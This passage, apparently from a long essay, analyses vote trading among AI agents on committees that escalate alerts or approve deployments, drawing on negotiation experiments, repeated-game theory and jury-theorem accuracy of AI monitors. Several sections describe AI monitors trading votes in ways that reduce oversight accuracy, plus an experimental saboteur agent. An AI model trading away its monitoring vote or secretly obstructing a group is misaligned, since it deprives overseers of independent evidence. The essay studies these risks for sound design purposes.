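The advantage of knowing less disappeared as the game got more complicated. With ten goods, knowing the exact values raised the joint gain for nine of the ten models, and GPT-5.1's rose from 63.8% to 80.4%. An AI committee with a long list of alerts and deployments is more like the ten-good game. Conversation can partly make up for missing information. In a smaller test where agents knew only their own values, allowing twelve messages instead of two raised GPT-5.1's joint gain by 30.6 percentage points. When agents knew the exact values, the extra messages added only 2.8 points.

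*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) compares agents with a stricter standard, the Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side does the best it can given its beliefs and updates them correctly after every offer. In 9,840 negotiations, a buyer who knew something about future demand negotiated a quantity and a payment with a seller who didn't. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba reached agreement 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible gains. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium. Under the experiment's assumption that delay reduces the value of a deal, it wiped out 21% to 34% of the possible gains.

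Weaker models also made deals they should have refused. The least capable group accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest. On a committee, such an agent might trade away the vote its principal cares about most. The principal could catch some of these mistakes by checking each deal against the agent's stated priorities, which requires no information about the other traders.

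How the two sides divided the gains depended heavily on their instructions. Liang and Xu told each agent how patient to be, and those settings accounted for 90% of the variation that the study's design could explain. If principals can choose such settings freely, the member whose agent gets the best terms in a vote trade may not be the one who cares most.

### From two traders to a committee

In almost all of these experiments, a deal affects only the people who make it, so when two players exchange chips, the third keeps the ones it had. A vote trade can also hurt committee members who aren't part of it, as when A and B exchange votes and C loses 6. A model that captures 98% of the gains from barter may therefore be very good at making vote trades that leave the committee as a whole worse off.

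In Jones's committee of 11 with uniform intensities, for example, agents that missed half of the available swaps at random would do only half as much harm as agents that completed them all. (This extends Jones's model and says nothing about which swaps real agents would miss.)

Searches of research preprints for logrolling, vote trading, legislatures and coalitions found no experiment in which AI agents trade votes, but they did find some related simulations. *PoliticalSim* (2026) models elections and debates in a parliament. In *Digital Pantheon* (2026), agents for Flemish parties negotiate a coalition agreement, which the study compares with the one the real parties signed after the 2019 election. This comparison tests whether the agreement is realistic, not whether it is good for the group. In *NomicLaw*, which comes closer to an unspoken exchange of votes, agents returned favours more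 when they all ran on the same model than when their models differed.

Two studies of AI agents that vote on packages are closer to committee bargaining. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), five agents negotiated over projects with five issues each. Each agent had private scores for every option, and a package needed four of the five votes. One agent secretly wanted the talks to fail. Every game had at least one package that met the minimum demands of all four honest agents, who could pass it without the fifth.

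AI agents often failed to find worthwhile trades. Groups running on Gemini 2.5 Flash reached a deal in 47.0% of games, and groups running on Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 41.5%. In these games, two of the honest agents had instructions to bargain hard, and they rejected most of the proposals that met their own minimum. Not all models had this difficulty, since DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini both reached agreement more than 94% of the time. But some of GPT-5.4 Mini's deals gave an agent less than it should have accepted, so a high agreement rate can be a sign that agents are accepting bad deals.

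The other study makes the payoffs visible, so hidden preferences can't explain its failures. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had three copies of a model represent three groups. One copy chose a plan from a menu, and all three voted on it. In each of 12 games with GPT-4.1, exactly one plan on the menu was better for every group than no deal. Ali ran each game in two ways under each voting rule, giving 24 votes per rule. Under majority rule, 15 plans passed, and each left a group worse off. Under unanimity, only two plans passed, and both helped every group.

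In a later set of 60 games with Qwen3-Next-80B under unanimity, the agent whose group stood to lose always asked for a plan that would benefit all three groups. The proposer offered such a plan in only 6 games. When Ali added a count of how many groups would gain from each plan, that number rose to 31. Choosing at random would have done about as well, since two of the four plans helped everyone. Here the agents failed at choosing which plan to put to a vote, even though they could see every number.

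A plan that leaves one group worse off can still raise the total points across all groups. In one of Ali's games, the three groups would get 41, 42 and 42 points without a deal, a total of 125. The agent at risk requested a plan that would have given them 51, 58 and 60, a total of 169. The proposer instead offered 77, 33 and 71, which had the highest total on the menu, 181. This plan would have left one group 9 points worse off, and that group's agent vetoed it. Ali counts the deals that left a group worse off and compares the lowest payoffs, but neither measure shows whether the 15 plans that passed under majority rule raised or lowered the total.

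## Why do voters keep their side of a trade, and would AI agents?

When a trade consists of promises, the member who votes last can take what it was promised and give nothing back. People often return the favour anyway, some because they expect to deal with the same colleagues again and some because they feel they owe it. AI agents can expect future dealings to depend on past trades only if they remember those trades, and no published experiment seems to have tested whether they return votes out of a sense of obligation. Reliable promises can also harm a committee, because they make harmful trades as reliable as useful ones.

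### The temptation to cheat

Suppose the committee of A, B and C votes on the alert (E) and then on the deployment (D). B votes for E as promised, and E passes. A now has its side of the trade, and voting for D as agreed would lower its payoff by 2.

| | Version 1, deal kept | Version 1, A cheats | Version 2, deal kept | Version 2, A cheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +7 | +9 | +1 | +3 |
| B | +7 | −2 | +1 | −2 |
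| C | −6 | −3 | −6 | −3 |
| Group | +8 | +4 | −4 | −2 |

A gains 2 by cheating in either version. In version 2 the committee gains as well, since the deal was bad for it. But if B expects A to cheat, it won't vote for E, and both proposals will fail. The committee then misses a gain of 8 in version 1 and avoids a loss of 4 in version 2.

Meeting several times doesn't help if everyone knows which meeting is the last. A will cheat in the last meeting, so B won't trade then. That means A has nothing to lose by cheating in the meeting before, and so on back to the first.

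### What future trades are worth

The reasoning changes if the agents don't know when their dealings will end. Suppose the same two proposals come up every round, and a broken deal ends all future trading. Let d be the weight an agent puts on the next round, allowing for the chance that there won't be one. At d = 0.5, a point next round is worth half a point now.

If each trader's favourite proposal is worth x to it, keeping the deal is worth x − 2 in every round, or (x − 2)/(1 − d) in total. Cheating is worth x once and nothing afterwards. The deal therefore holds if:

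(x − 2)/(1 − d) ≥ x, or d ≥ 2/x

| Value of favourite (x) | Effect of the deal on the group | Smallest d at which it holds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (version 2) | −4 | 0.67 |
| 4 | −2 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 7 | +4 | 0.29 |
| 9 (version 1) | +8 | 0.22 |

At any d from 2/9 up to 2/3, the helpful deal in version 1 holds and the harmful one in version 2 collapses. Reputation then screens out trades with small gains, much as a fee for trading would. This is an inference from one example, and it depends on d. Above 0.4, some harmful deals also hold, and at 0.9 almost all do.

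It depends even more on the stakes staying the same. Suppose each round is equally likely to be version 1 or version 2. A loses 2 by keeping a promise in either version, and the trades it would lose by cheating are worth 4 a round on average. Every deal then holds if d is at least 1/3. This includes the harmful deals, which would have needed 2/3 on their own, because cheating on one of them would also end the good trades.

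### Larger coalitions and generous outsiders

Members can also make a deal safer by adding more members to the coalition. Carrubba and Volden (2000) modelled a legislature that chooses its own voting rule and forms coalitions to trade votes, in *Coalitional Politics and Logrolling in Legislative Institutions*. As Macé and Treibich (2023) describe it in *A Model of Repeated Collective Decisions*, a coalition puts a series of bills to a vote, each of which benefits one coalition member at everyone else's expense. A member whose bill has already passed is in A's position. If the coalition is a bare majority, that member can defeat the next bill and avoid its share of the cost. With one extra member in the coalition, the bill passes despite a single defection, so the defector saves nothing.

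Carrubba and Volden conclude that coalitions will be "minimally necessary", meaning just large enough to sustain cooperation. A and B cannot enlarge theirs, because C has no proposal of its own to trade. In a bigger committee, impatient traders might add members in cases where A and B would have to give up. A low d would then prevent fewer harmful trades than the example suggests.

An outsider may also be able to break up a deal. *Generous legislators?*, which presents another repeated-game model, finds that members who lose from a vote trade may do this by offering their own support. C could promise to vote for E if A votes against D. A would then get 9 instead of 7 in version 1, or 3 instead of 1 in version 2, and C would lose 3 instead of 6. B would be left with −2, as if A had cheated. This offer can work only because A still controls its vote on D. If A and B had physically swapped ballots,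 B would hold two of the three ballots on D and C's offer would be useless.

### What hidden stakes do to cooperation

B can tell whether A broke an explicit promise by seeing how A voted, even if A's preference intensities are hidden. But before the trade, B has to guess whether A will keep its word, and that depends on how much A values future trades, which B can't see.

Macé and Treibich study a more ambitious kind of cooperation. Without making deals, members vote for proposals that help the committee as a whole, even ones that leave them somewhat worse off, because a breach would end the arrangement. In one of their examples, three members face two kinds of proposal. Under a contested proposal, one member gains 5, another gains 1, and the third loses 3. Under a narrow proposal, one member gains 5 and the other two lose 1 each. The members' positions are random each time.

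Both kinds of proposal raise the group's total by 3, but under simple majority rule only contested proposals pass if members vote for their immediate interests. If a share p of proposals are contested, members can sustain a norm of passing everything when d is at least 1/(2 − p) under majority rule, or at least 3/4 under unanimity. For example, if nine out of ten proposals are contested, cooperation requires a d of about 0.91 under majority rule but only 0.75 under unanimity. Members have more to lose under unanimity because no proposals would pass after cooperation broke down, whereas 90% would still pass under majority rule.

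A norm of this kind would be better for the group than any deal between A and B, since it would pass both proposals in version 1 and neither in version 2. Macé and Treibich conclude in *Repeated Majority Voting* (2024), a later version of their work, that repetition may make majority voting significantly more efficient. But their 2023 model assumes that everyone sees everyone's gains and losses, which members need to know to recognise a good proposal and punish someone who votes against it. Macé and Treibich show that the norm can hold under a little uncertainty, but an agent that can't tell version 1 from version 2 faces much more.

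The theory for hidden stakes is less encouraging. *Preference Intensities in Repeated Collective Decision-Making* covers committees whose members know only their own payoffs and can't pay one another. For two-person committees, simple voting is often the best possible rule, however patient the members are. By contrast, Carrasco and Fuchs find in *From Equals to Despots* that groups of extremely patient members can come as close as they like to the best outcome. But in the long run, the best scheme always leads the group to adopt one member's favourite action every time.

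### Favours without a future

People sometimes return a favour even when they have nothing to gain by it. Fischbacher and Schudy (2010), in *Reciprocity and Resistance to Comprehensive Reform*, put 219 students at the University of Konstanz into committees of three. Each committee voted on three bills in turn by simple majority. Each bill gave one member 6 points and took 2 points from each of the others, and everyone could see these payoffs. The students couldn't communicate, and the computer reshuffled the committees after each of 12 rounds, so nobody could build a reputation.

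If everyone had been selfish, every bill would have failed. A member who votes for someone else's bill pays 2 points for a chance of getting 6 back, which is worthwhile only if the chance is above one in three. (For B, the same calculation gives 2/9 in version 1 and 2/3 in version 2.)

Some committees voted openly, while in others members saw only whether each bill had passed. The table shows how often students voted for a bill that would reduce their points.

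| | First bill | Second bill | Third bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open ballot | 67% | 40% | 15% |
| Secret ballot | 35% | 22% | 10% |

Support fell from bill to bill because members had fewer favours left to hope for. *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, a follow-up by Fischbacher and Schudy, gives more detail on who returned whose support. With open ballots, the member who benefited from the first bill returned the second member's support 39% of the time and the third member's 25% of the time. Members who hadn't received support gave it less than 5% of the time. Voting for the first bill raised the second member's expected payoff by 1.15 points with open ballots and lowered it by 0.31 points with secret ones.

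So most favours went unreturned, but enough people returned them to make trust worthwhile when votes were public. People also returned favours less often as the 12 rounds went on. These students had no reputation at stake, so colleagues who meet every week would probably keep their deals more often.

This trust was not always good for the group. In some sessions, the committee first voted on a package of all three bills, which would have given every member 2 points but needed unanimous support. With open ballots, the member whose own bill would come first in the separate votes vetoed the package 47% of the time, compared with 25% with secret ballots. These members learned that a veto raised their expected points from 6 to 7.5, and their veto rate rose from about 20% in early rounds to about 70% in late ones.

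The other two members earned less as a result. Fischbacher and Schudy's figures for the three positions add up to about 15.1 points for a committee with open ballots after a veto, compared with 18 from the package. With secret ballots, the total after a veto was lower, at about 14.0, but vetoes were less common. Overall, committees earned roughly 16 points under either system.

The order of the votes also matters, because the member whose proposal comes later has to trust the other, who could cheat by not returning the support. When a chair chose the order in the follow-up, the chair's own proposal went first in 61% of cases. With secret ballots, chairs were more likely than other members to repay support. A program that decides when an AI committee sees each alert or deployment has the same control over who goes first, even if its designer didn't intend it.

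Both experiments made everyone's payoffs public, so a vote for a colleague's bill was clearly a favour. When preferences are hidden, A may not know whether B voted for E as a favour or because B wanted E to pass, so A might feel it owes nothing. Fischbacher and Schudy suggest that trust and reciprocity may matter less when preferences are private.

### Vote trading in the US Congress

Legislators usually can't enforce their trades either. The public record shows whether a partner kept a promise, but complaining in public would reveal a deal they wanted to keep secret. Guerrero and Matter (2016), in *Revealing the Anatomy of Vote Trading*, looked for such deals in more than 9 million votes over 40 years. They used lopsided votes to estimate each legislator's political position. Then, among votes decided by a margin of five or fewer, they identified legislators who had unexpectedly voted yes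 on a bill that a colleague had sponsored. They counted the pair as a likely trade if the colleague had done the same in return and both seemed to gain.

Guerrero and Matter found more of this mutual support than random deviations would produce. It was more common in the Senate, where terms last six years, than in the House, where they last two. That fits the idea that a longer future together makes deals easier to keep, although the chambers differ in many other ways. Trading fell sharply in recent, highly polarised congresses. Guerrero and Matter can't tell which pairs made a deal.

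Outside relationships seem to help too. In *Logrolling in the U.S. Congress*, Stratmann (1995) found widespread vote trading on subsidies for cities, labour and farms, and the Democratic party helped its members arrange the trades. In *Logrolling in Congress*, Battaglini, Leone Sciabolazza and Patacchini found that legislators with personal ties from school tended to vote together, depending on how much a bill mattered to their agendas. This didn't seem to make them more effective at legislating, but it strongly predicted promotion to leadership. A member may keep a deal for the sake of a career or a friendship, but an AI agent has neither unless its designer supplies a substitute.

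None of this measures whether the trades were good for Congress as a whole, let alone for the public.

### Memory and enforcement for AI agents

A language model doesn't remember earlier sessions unless its designer stores a record and supplies it in later sessions. Without that record, B can't refuse to deal with an agent that cheated it yesterday. Then d is effectively zero between sessions, and no deal that depends on future trades can hold.

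With a permanent record, d could be close to 1. An agent that votes every few minutes has little reason to care less about the next vote than about this one. If it has a 99% chance of meeting the same partners again, a deal holds whenever x is above about 2.02, so nearly all the harmful deals hold too. In the example, reputation screens out bad trades only when d is intermediate, which may rarely be the case for AI agents unless someone deliberately arranges it.

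A designer could try to create one. If the committee had a 60% chance of breaking up for good after each round, and the agents cared equally about all rounds, d would be 0.4 and only deals with x of at least 5 would hold. But the designer would need to know how much C loses to choose that probability, and it would work only if the stakes stayed the same.

Software could also enforce the swap, for example by locking in both votes at once. That removes the temptation to cheat, which would otherwise screen out some trades. Every trade that benefits both traders then goes through, so A and B make their deal in version 2 as readily as in version 1. An agent trained never to break a promise would have the same effect. But Riker and Brams's three voters all ended up worse off even though, as Casella and Macé point out, their trades were fully enforceable.

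A right to cancel could prevent the worst of these outcomes. Fischbacher and Schudy describe experiments from 1980 by Richard McKelvey and Peter Ordeshook, in which some committees could undo binding trades if everyone involved agreed. When trading had left everyone worse off, either members eventually cancelled all the trades or a majority imposed its own preferred outcome. But cancellation by consent wouldn't protect C in version 2, because A and B would want to keep their deal.

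### Trust among AI agents

For reputation to work, agents must notice bad behaviour, remember it and act on it. Sarker and colleagues tested all three in an October 2026 study in which five agents negotiated over packages and one secretly wanted the talks to fail. The same agents played 20 games in a row. After each game, every agent rated how much it trusted each of the others, and it carried only these ratings into the next game.

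By the fifth game of the main experiment, honest agents gave the saboteur their lowest rating in 82.5% to 100% of assessments, depending on the model and the rating method. When a proposal met their own minimum demands, they were also 9 to 40 percentage points more likely to accept it if it came from an agent they trusted.

But the ratings alone never significantly raised the rate of agreement. When the instructions also explained how to use trust in proposals and votes, groups running on Grok 4.1 Fast agreed more often, with the rate rising from 45.5% to 68.5% in the best case. The same instructions with random ratings made no significant difference, so the agents needed both the information in the ratings and the advice. Gemini 2.5 Flash formed the most accurate ratings but benefited less from them.

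No agent in these games promised a vote in return for another, so the ratings measured obstruction, not broken deals. Still, the results suggest that B might recognise A as a cheat but not carry out the threat meant to keep A honest. A designer who relies on reputation should probably tell the agents what to do after someone breaks a deal.

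## What if the vote is meant to serve someone else's goal?

A committee that escalates alerts or approves deployments is there to make correct decisions for its principal. The sum of the agents' own gains doesn't measure how correct those decisions are. If the agents share the principal's goal, each vote is evidence about which decision is correct. A trade then helps when it moves votes to an agent that judges the question much better than the others do. Other trades usually lose evidence, because an agent that trades its vote away no longer votes on its own judgment.

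In version 1 of the committee of A, B and C, trading adds 8 to the agents' total whether the deployment works or brings down the company's servers.

Economists have long studied voting as a way to pool information as well as to settle conflicts of interest. Piketty (1999), in *The information-aggregation approach to political institutions*, surveys this work and calls it a comeback for Condorcet, whose jury theorem started it. Nitzan and Paroush's *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982) gives the example of a firm run by the heads of production, marketing and personnel, who share an objective but differ in how well they can identify the right decision.

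### Three equally good monitors

Suppose A, B and C are now monitors with a shared goal. Each catches 80% of harmful cases and raises a false alarm on 10% of harmless ones. Their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one monitor doesn't make a mistake by another more likely. The committee escalates a case if at least two of the three vote to do so:

chance of catching a harmful case = 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

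chance of a false alarm on a harmless case = 0.1³ + 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.028

The committee therefore catches 89.6% of harmful cases with 2.8% false alarms, which is better than any one monitor on both counts. Now suppose A and B trade votes across two cases, so that each controls two of the three votes on one case and decides it alone. The committee then catches 80% of harmful cases with 10% false alarms, the same rates the principal would get from a single monitor.

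In 10,000 cases, 100 of them harmful, a committee whose agents didn't trade votes would catch about 90 of the harmful cases and raise 277 false alarms. If the agents traded on every case, the committee would catch 80 and raise 990 false alarms.

One swap matters much less in a large committee. With 11 members who are each right 80% of the time, majority rule is right 98.8% of the time, or 98.0% if one member holds another's vote.

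### When one agent knows more

Trading looks much better if the agents have different expertise. Suppose A is right 90% of the time on one issue, while B and C are right 60% of the time. On a second issue, B is the 90% expert and the other two are right 60% of the time. The chance that majority rule gets either issue right is:

0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 + 2 × (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.4) + 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.792

So the committee is right 79.2% of the time, less often than its expert would be alone. If A and B swap votes so that each casts two votes on the issue it knows best, the committee is right 90% of the time on each issue. If the issues are unrelated, the chance of getting both right rises from 63% to 81%.

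The swap depends on the agents knowing who the expert is. If the extra vote goes to one of the 60% agents by mistake, accuracy falls from 79.2% to 60%. The possible loss is larger than the possible gain, so the swap is worthwhile only if the agents identify the expert correctly at least 64% of the time.

### How much weight a vote deserves

One rule explains both examples. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, show that when errors are independent and both answers are equally likely at the start, the most accurate committee weights each member's vote by the logarithm of its odds of being right:

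weight = ln( p / (1 − p) )

Here p is the member's accuracy. The weight is 0.41 for an agent that is right 60% of the time, 1.39 at 80% and 2.20 at 90%. The weights are logarithms because independent evidence multiplies odds, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. A 90% expert is nine times as likely to vote for the right answer as for the wrong one, so its vote multiplies the odds by 9. A 60% agent's vote multiplies them by 1.5. If the expert votes yes and both 60% agents vote no, the odds are 9 / (1.5 × 1.5), or 4 to 1 in favour of yes, so the expert should win.

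If the two others were each right more than 75% of the time, they would be more likely to be right than the expert when they both voted against it. At 80%, for example, majority rule is right 92.8% of the time, and giving the expert a second vote would lower that to 90%.

Small changes in accuracy can therefore change which voting rule is best. In one of Shapley and Grofman's examples, three members have accuracies of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, and the best member should decide alone. If the weakest improves to 0.65, simple majority becomes the best rule. But each member's best weight depends only on its own accuracy, so a principal could calculate it once and use it on any committee.

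Trading whole votes can only approximate these weights. Shapley and Grofman also describe a committee with two experts who are right 90% of the time and three members who are right 60% of the time. Majority rule is right 87.7% of the time, less often than either expert alone. The best weights raise this to 92.7% by following the experts when they agree and letting the other three break ties. Trading five indivisible votes can achieve at most 91.8% (calculated from their example). A principal who knows the accuracies would do better to set the weights directly.

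*A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1984) extends the rule to cases where one answer is more likely from the start or one kind of mistake is worse than the other. The committee adds up the weights of the yes votes, subtracts those of the no votes, and says yes if the total is above a threshold. The threshold depends on the prior odds (the odds before anyone votes) and on how bad each mistake would be. If one answer is likely enough, or wrongly rejecting it would be bad enough, the votes can't change the decision and the principal has no reason to ask for them.

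Nitzan and Paroush assume that an agent is equally accurate whichever answer is right. That isn't true of the monitors, but the same reasoning works. A vote to escalate multiplies the principal's estimate of the odds of harm by 0.8/0.1, or 8, and a vote against divides it by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. These factors are the same for all three monitors, so the principal should count their votes equally, and a trade that gives one monitor two votes moves the committee away from the best weights.

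### What an honest trader would want

Agents that share a goal don't need anything in return for their votes. A 60% agent that wants the right answer should be glad to abstain and let the expert decide. In *Aggregating Information by Voting*, McMurray (2012) models elections where voters share a goal and finds that some abstain in deference to better-informed voters, but people with moderate expertise keep voting even when there are many experts. An agent that demands something in return for deferring may be pursuing an aim of its own.

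The agents could also report how confident they are, so that nobody has to trade votes. In an article in *Social Choice and Welfare*, Dietrich shows that the best rule for combining such reports needs no separate estimate of each member's competence, because a report of 90% already counts for more than one of 60%. This works only if the reports are accurate. An agent that is right only 60% of the time when it says 90% would get far too much weight.

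Trades that agents make for their own ends can still happen to help the principal. A security reviewer may care most about alerts and also be the best judge of them. If it trades some of its say over deployments for more say over alerts, the result resembles the swap between experts. But a reviewer whose score rises with every escalation, justified or not, may vote to escalate everything. Its vote then provides no evidence about the case, and if a trade gave it control, it would escalate all cases, including the harmless ones.

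So it matters a great deal whether the designer rewards an agent for a particular outcome or for being right. Suppose A gets 9 points when the committee decides the alert correctly and 2 when it decides the deployment correctly, while B's points are the other way round. If each agent is right 80% of the time, a swap would lower the committee's accuracy on both decisions from 89.6% to 80%, so A and B would both refuse it. If each is the expert on the decision it cares more about, as in the second example, the swap raises accuracy on both to 90%, and both would accept. In these examples, selfish agents make the trades the principal would want, provided they know how accurate everyone is. An agent that overrates its own judgement would accept bad trades too.

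### When agents make the same mistakes

The assumption that voters err independently is the weakest one here. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the original jury theorem's requirements, including that no voter influences another, and then models an opinion leader who doesn't vote but influences those who do. A vote trade violates that requirement in a similar way, because one member's vote follows another's judgement. AI agents often make the same mistakes even when they don't trade votes or communicate.

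Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on whether to approve items such as factual claims, solutions to maths problems and computer programs. In their model, each agent's judgement has a shared part and a private part. The correlation ρ measures how much is shared, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for agents that always err together. For pairs of open-weight models from different families, ρ averaged about 0.6. For repeated samples from one model, the median was 1.00, and a majority vote of three samples was hardly better than a single sample.

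Shared errors limit what any number of votes can achieve. If every agent has accuracy p above one half, the error rate of a majority falls towards this floor as the committee grows:

lowest error rate = Φ( −Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ )

Φ is the standard normal distribution function and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. For agents that are right 80% of the time with ρ at 0.6, the floor is 13.9%. A vote among an unlimited number of these agents would be right 86.1% of the time, compared with 89.6% for a vote among just three independent ones.

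This changes both examples, in opposite directions. With ρ at 0.6, the three monitors catch 83.0% of harmful cases under majority rule, so a trade that lets one monitor decide lowers the catch rate by 3 percentage points instead of 9.6. If the monitors always agree, the trade doesn't change the catch rate, because the other two add no independent judgment. In the example with experts, shared errors make trading more valuable. Two agents that are each right 60% of the time and always agree will outvote the expert whenever they disagree with it, so the committee is right only 60% of the time. Moving one of their votes to the expert raises that to 90%.

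Shapley and Grofman suggest treating members whose errors are related as a bloc. Each bloc settles on one answer, which gets a single weight based on the bloc's accuracy. In their example, nine voters fall into three groups, and errors are related within each group. A vote by all nine is right 88.6% of the time, but if each group first decides by majority and the majority of those three decisions wins, the result is right 90.5% of the time. A committee with five copies of one model and two other agents could likewise give the copies one vote between them.

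Agents whose errors are unrelated are harder to find. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared more than 350 models and found that the larger and more accurate ones had highly correlated errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. After adjusting for ability and subject, Li and Hai found no clear link between models being in the same family and sharing errors on bad items. The number of brands on a committee is therefore a poor guide to how many independent opinions it has, and measuring how correlated the agents' errors are is safer.

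### Panels of AI reviewers

Peer review is a realistic test because reviewers are supposed to share a goal and notice different things. In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026) had up to eight language models from different families review 1,404 submissions to machine-learning conferences. Individual models agreed with human reviewers' scores about as well as other humans did. But eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, because the models' errors were two to four times as correlated as the humans'. Together, the eight also missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised.

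The AI reviewers moved closer to one another during the rebuttal and discussion stages, but their shared errors remained. Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including more varied models and instructions against conformity, but none both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores. According to Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026), the study also had nine AI systems make the final decision. All nine contradicted the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews and on 5.8% when they read human ones.

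These comparisons judge the models against human opinion, which can be wrong. The main count of missed weaknesses also gave the models no credit for problems that only they found. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI reviews better than those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. That result is compatible with correlated errors, since eight reviews can each be excellent even if the eighth adds little to the first seven. *Position: Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, which compared human and AI reviews for a 2026 conference, also reports excessive agreement among AI reviewers.

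*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) gives more encouraging evidence about pooling. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and together they caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information. Because different systems notice different errors, a trade that keeps one system from reporting what it found can make the committee miss an error that only that system caught.

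### What the vote count tells the principal

A principal can learn more from a vote than which side won. When members are independent and equally accurate, the strength of the evidence depends on the margin. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives the example of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is 8 to 6.

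Vote trading makes this reading unreliable. If one of the eight voted against its own judgement to repay a favour, the agents' judgements were actually split 7 to 7. The principal would put the odds that the majority is right at better than 5 to 1, when the true odds were even.

Sasahara and colleagues also show that good committees should disagree often. They count a panel as visibly split if at least two members are on each side. By their formula, seven independent agents that are each right 80% of the time would be split on 42% of questions, although their majority would be right 96.7% of the time. As a panel grows, splits and correct majorities both become nearly certain. If each member is right less than 80% of the time, splits eventually become more common than correct majorities. This happens at 14 members if each is right 70% of the time, and at 6 if each is right 60% of the time.

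A committee that rarely splits may therefore be sharing errors. High accuracy or easy questions could also explain the agreement, and Sasahara and colleagues recommend allowing for both before drawing a conclusion. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) had three models from different companies judge whether reviews had found specific planted errors, and 93.5% of the 4,084 verdicts were unanimous. Independent judges would each have to be right about 97.8% of the time to agree that often. The agreement rate alone can't show whether these judges were that accurate.

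Trading also makes unanimous votes more common. On harmful cases, the three independent monitors are unanimous 52% of the time, but if one of them casts two votes, all three votes match 68% of the time. The committee looks more certain after the trade even though it is less accurate.

In extreme cases, unanimity is evidence that the voters are wrong. Shapley and Grofman imagine three voters, one of whom is certain to be wrong, though nobody knows which. If all three agree, they must all be wrong. Li and Hai find a milder effect in their model, where unanimous approval can be weaker evidence of quality when agents share more errors on bad proposals than on good ones.

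### Majority, unanimity or any single vote

The principal also chooses how many votes the committee needs to act. The table compares three rules for the three monitors. Each cell gives the share of harmful cases the committee escalates, followed by its false alarm rate on harmless ones. The last column uses Li and Hai's model with ρ = 0.6 for both harmful and harmless cases.

| Votes needed to escalate | Independent errors | After one monitor hands its vote to another | Shared errors, no trade |
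|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 51.2%, 0.1% | 64.0%, 1.0% | 63.4%, 2.2% |
| Two of three | 89.6%, 2.8% | 80.0%, 10.0% | 83.0%, 7.3% |
| Any one | 99.2%, 27.1% | 96.0%, 19.0% | 93.6%, 20.5% |

A deployment that needs unanimous approval belongs in the bottom row because one objection can stop it. This rule lets through very few bad deployments, but it also stops many good ones.

Vote trading and shared errors have similar effects. Both weaken the protection each rule offers, causing more false alarms when all three agents must agree and more misses when any one can escalate. Only majority rule produces more false alarms and more misses.

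The best rule depends on how common harm is and how much each mistake costs. If one case in a hundred is harmful and errors are independent, two votes out of three is the best rule when a missed case costs between about 7 and 251 times as much as a false alarm. Below that range, the committee should require all three votes, at least until false alarms cost more than about five times as much as misses, when it should escalate nothing. Above the range, any single vote should be enough, until a miss costs more than about 9,000 false alarms and the principal should simply escalate everything. With shared errors, the range for majority rule shrinks to roughly 25 to 120. (These ranges follow from the accuracies in the table.)

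As in Jones's lopsided population, a trade can appear to help because the principal has chosen the wrong rule. If one miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, majority rule is best for independent monitors. A committee that escalates on any single vote would do better after a trade, because losing one monitor's judgement cuts the false alarms. Changing the threshold to two votes would help much more. No trade can beat the best threshold in this example, since trading only removes information the committee could have used.

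Li and Hai's measurements suggest that choosing the threshold matters more than modelling the shared errors. They estimated each model's error rates on half of the items and tested their choice of threshold on the other half, with committees of three to nine agents. Choosing a threshold based on the losses from errors, while treating the errors as independent, cut the expected loss from 60.25 under majority rule to 52.50 on their scale. Allowing for shared errors cut it further to 50.77. This changed the threshold in about 41% of cases but usually didn't change the result by much.

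Some working systems give every critic a veto. In *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals*, Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues (2026) describe their company's system of more than 50 agents with common goals but opposing incentives. They chose vetoes over a voting council so that a specialist can stop an error everyone else has missed. They report that the system intercepts over 90% of errors before a user sees them, at an overhead of 38.6%. The interception rate doesn't show how often the critics reject good work. Litvak didn't measure false alarms either, so the 93 errors the pooled systems caught may have come with many mistaken complaints.

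*Auditing AI peer reviewers* uses a compromise in which three judges decide by majority, but a split or low-confidence verdict goes to one judge that reads the whole paper. Only 6.5% of the verdicts were split, so splits rarely triggered the extra check. A principal could send split or low-confidence cases to a human instead.

A rule that lets any one monitor escalate a case depends on each monitor voting independently. Nearly a tenth of the harmful cases caught under this rule receive only one vote to escalate, and the committee could miss such a case if that monitor had promised its vote to a colleague. Having the monitors judge each case separately, without knowing one another's votes or being able to transfer their own, protects the evidence that the principal wants from them.

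## Which rules register intensity with less harm?

When intensities are hidden, the most promising rules let each member move its own votes from one decision to another. Giving each member one extra vote to use on the decision that matters most to it usually improves on majority rule. Quadratic voting with voices can do even better if members vote sincerely. Markets in which members sell votes for money generally do worse than majority rule. None of these rules prevents agents that can talk to each other from also logrolling.

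### Votes for money

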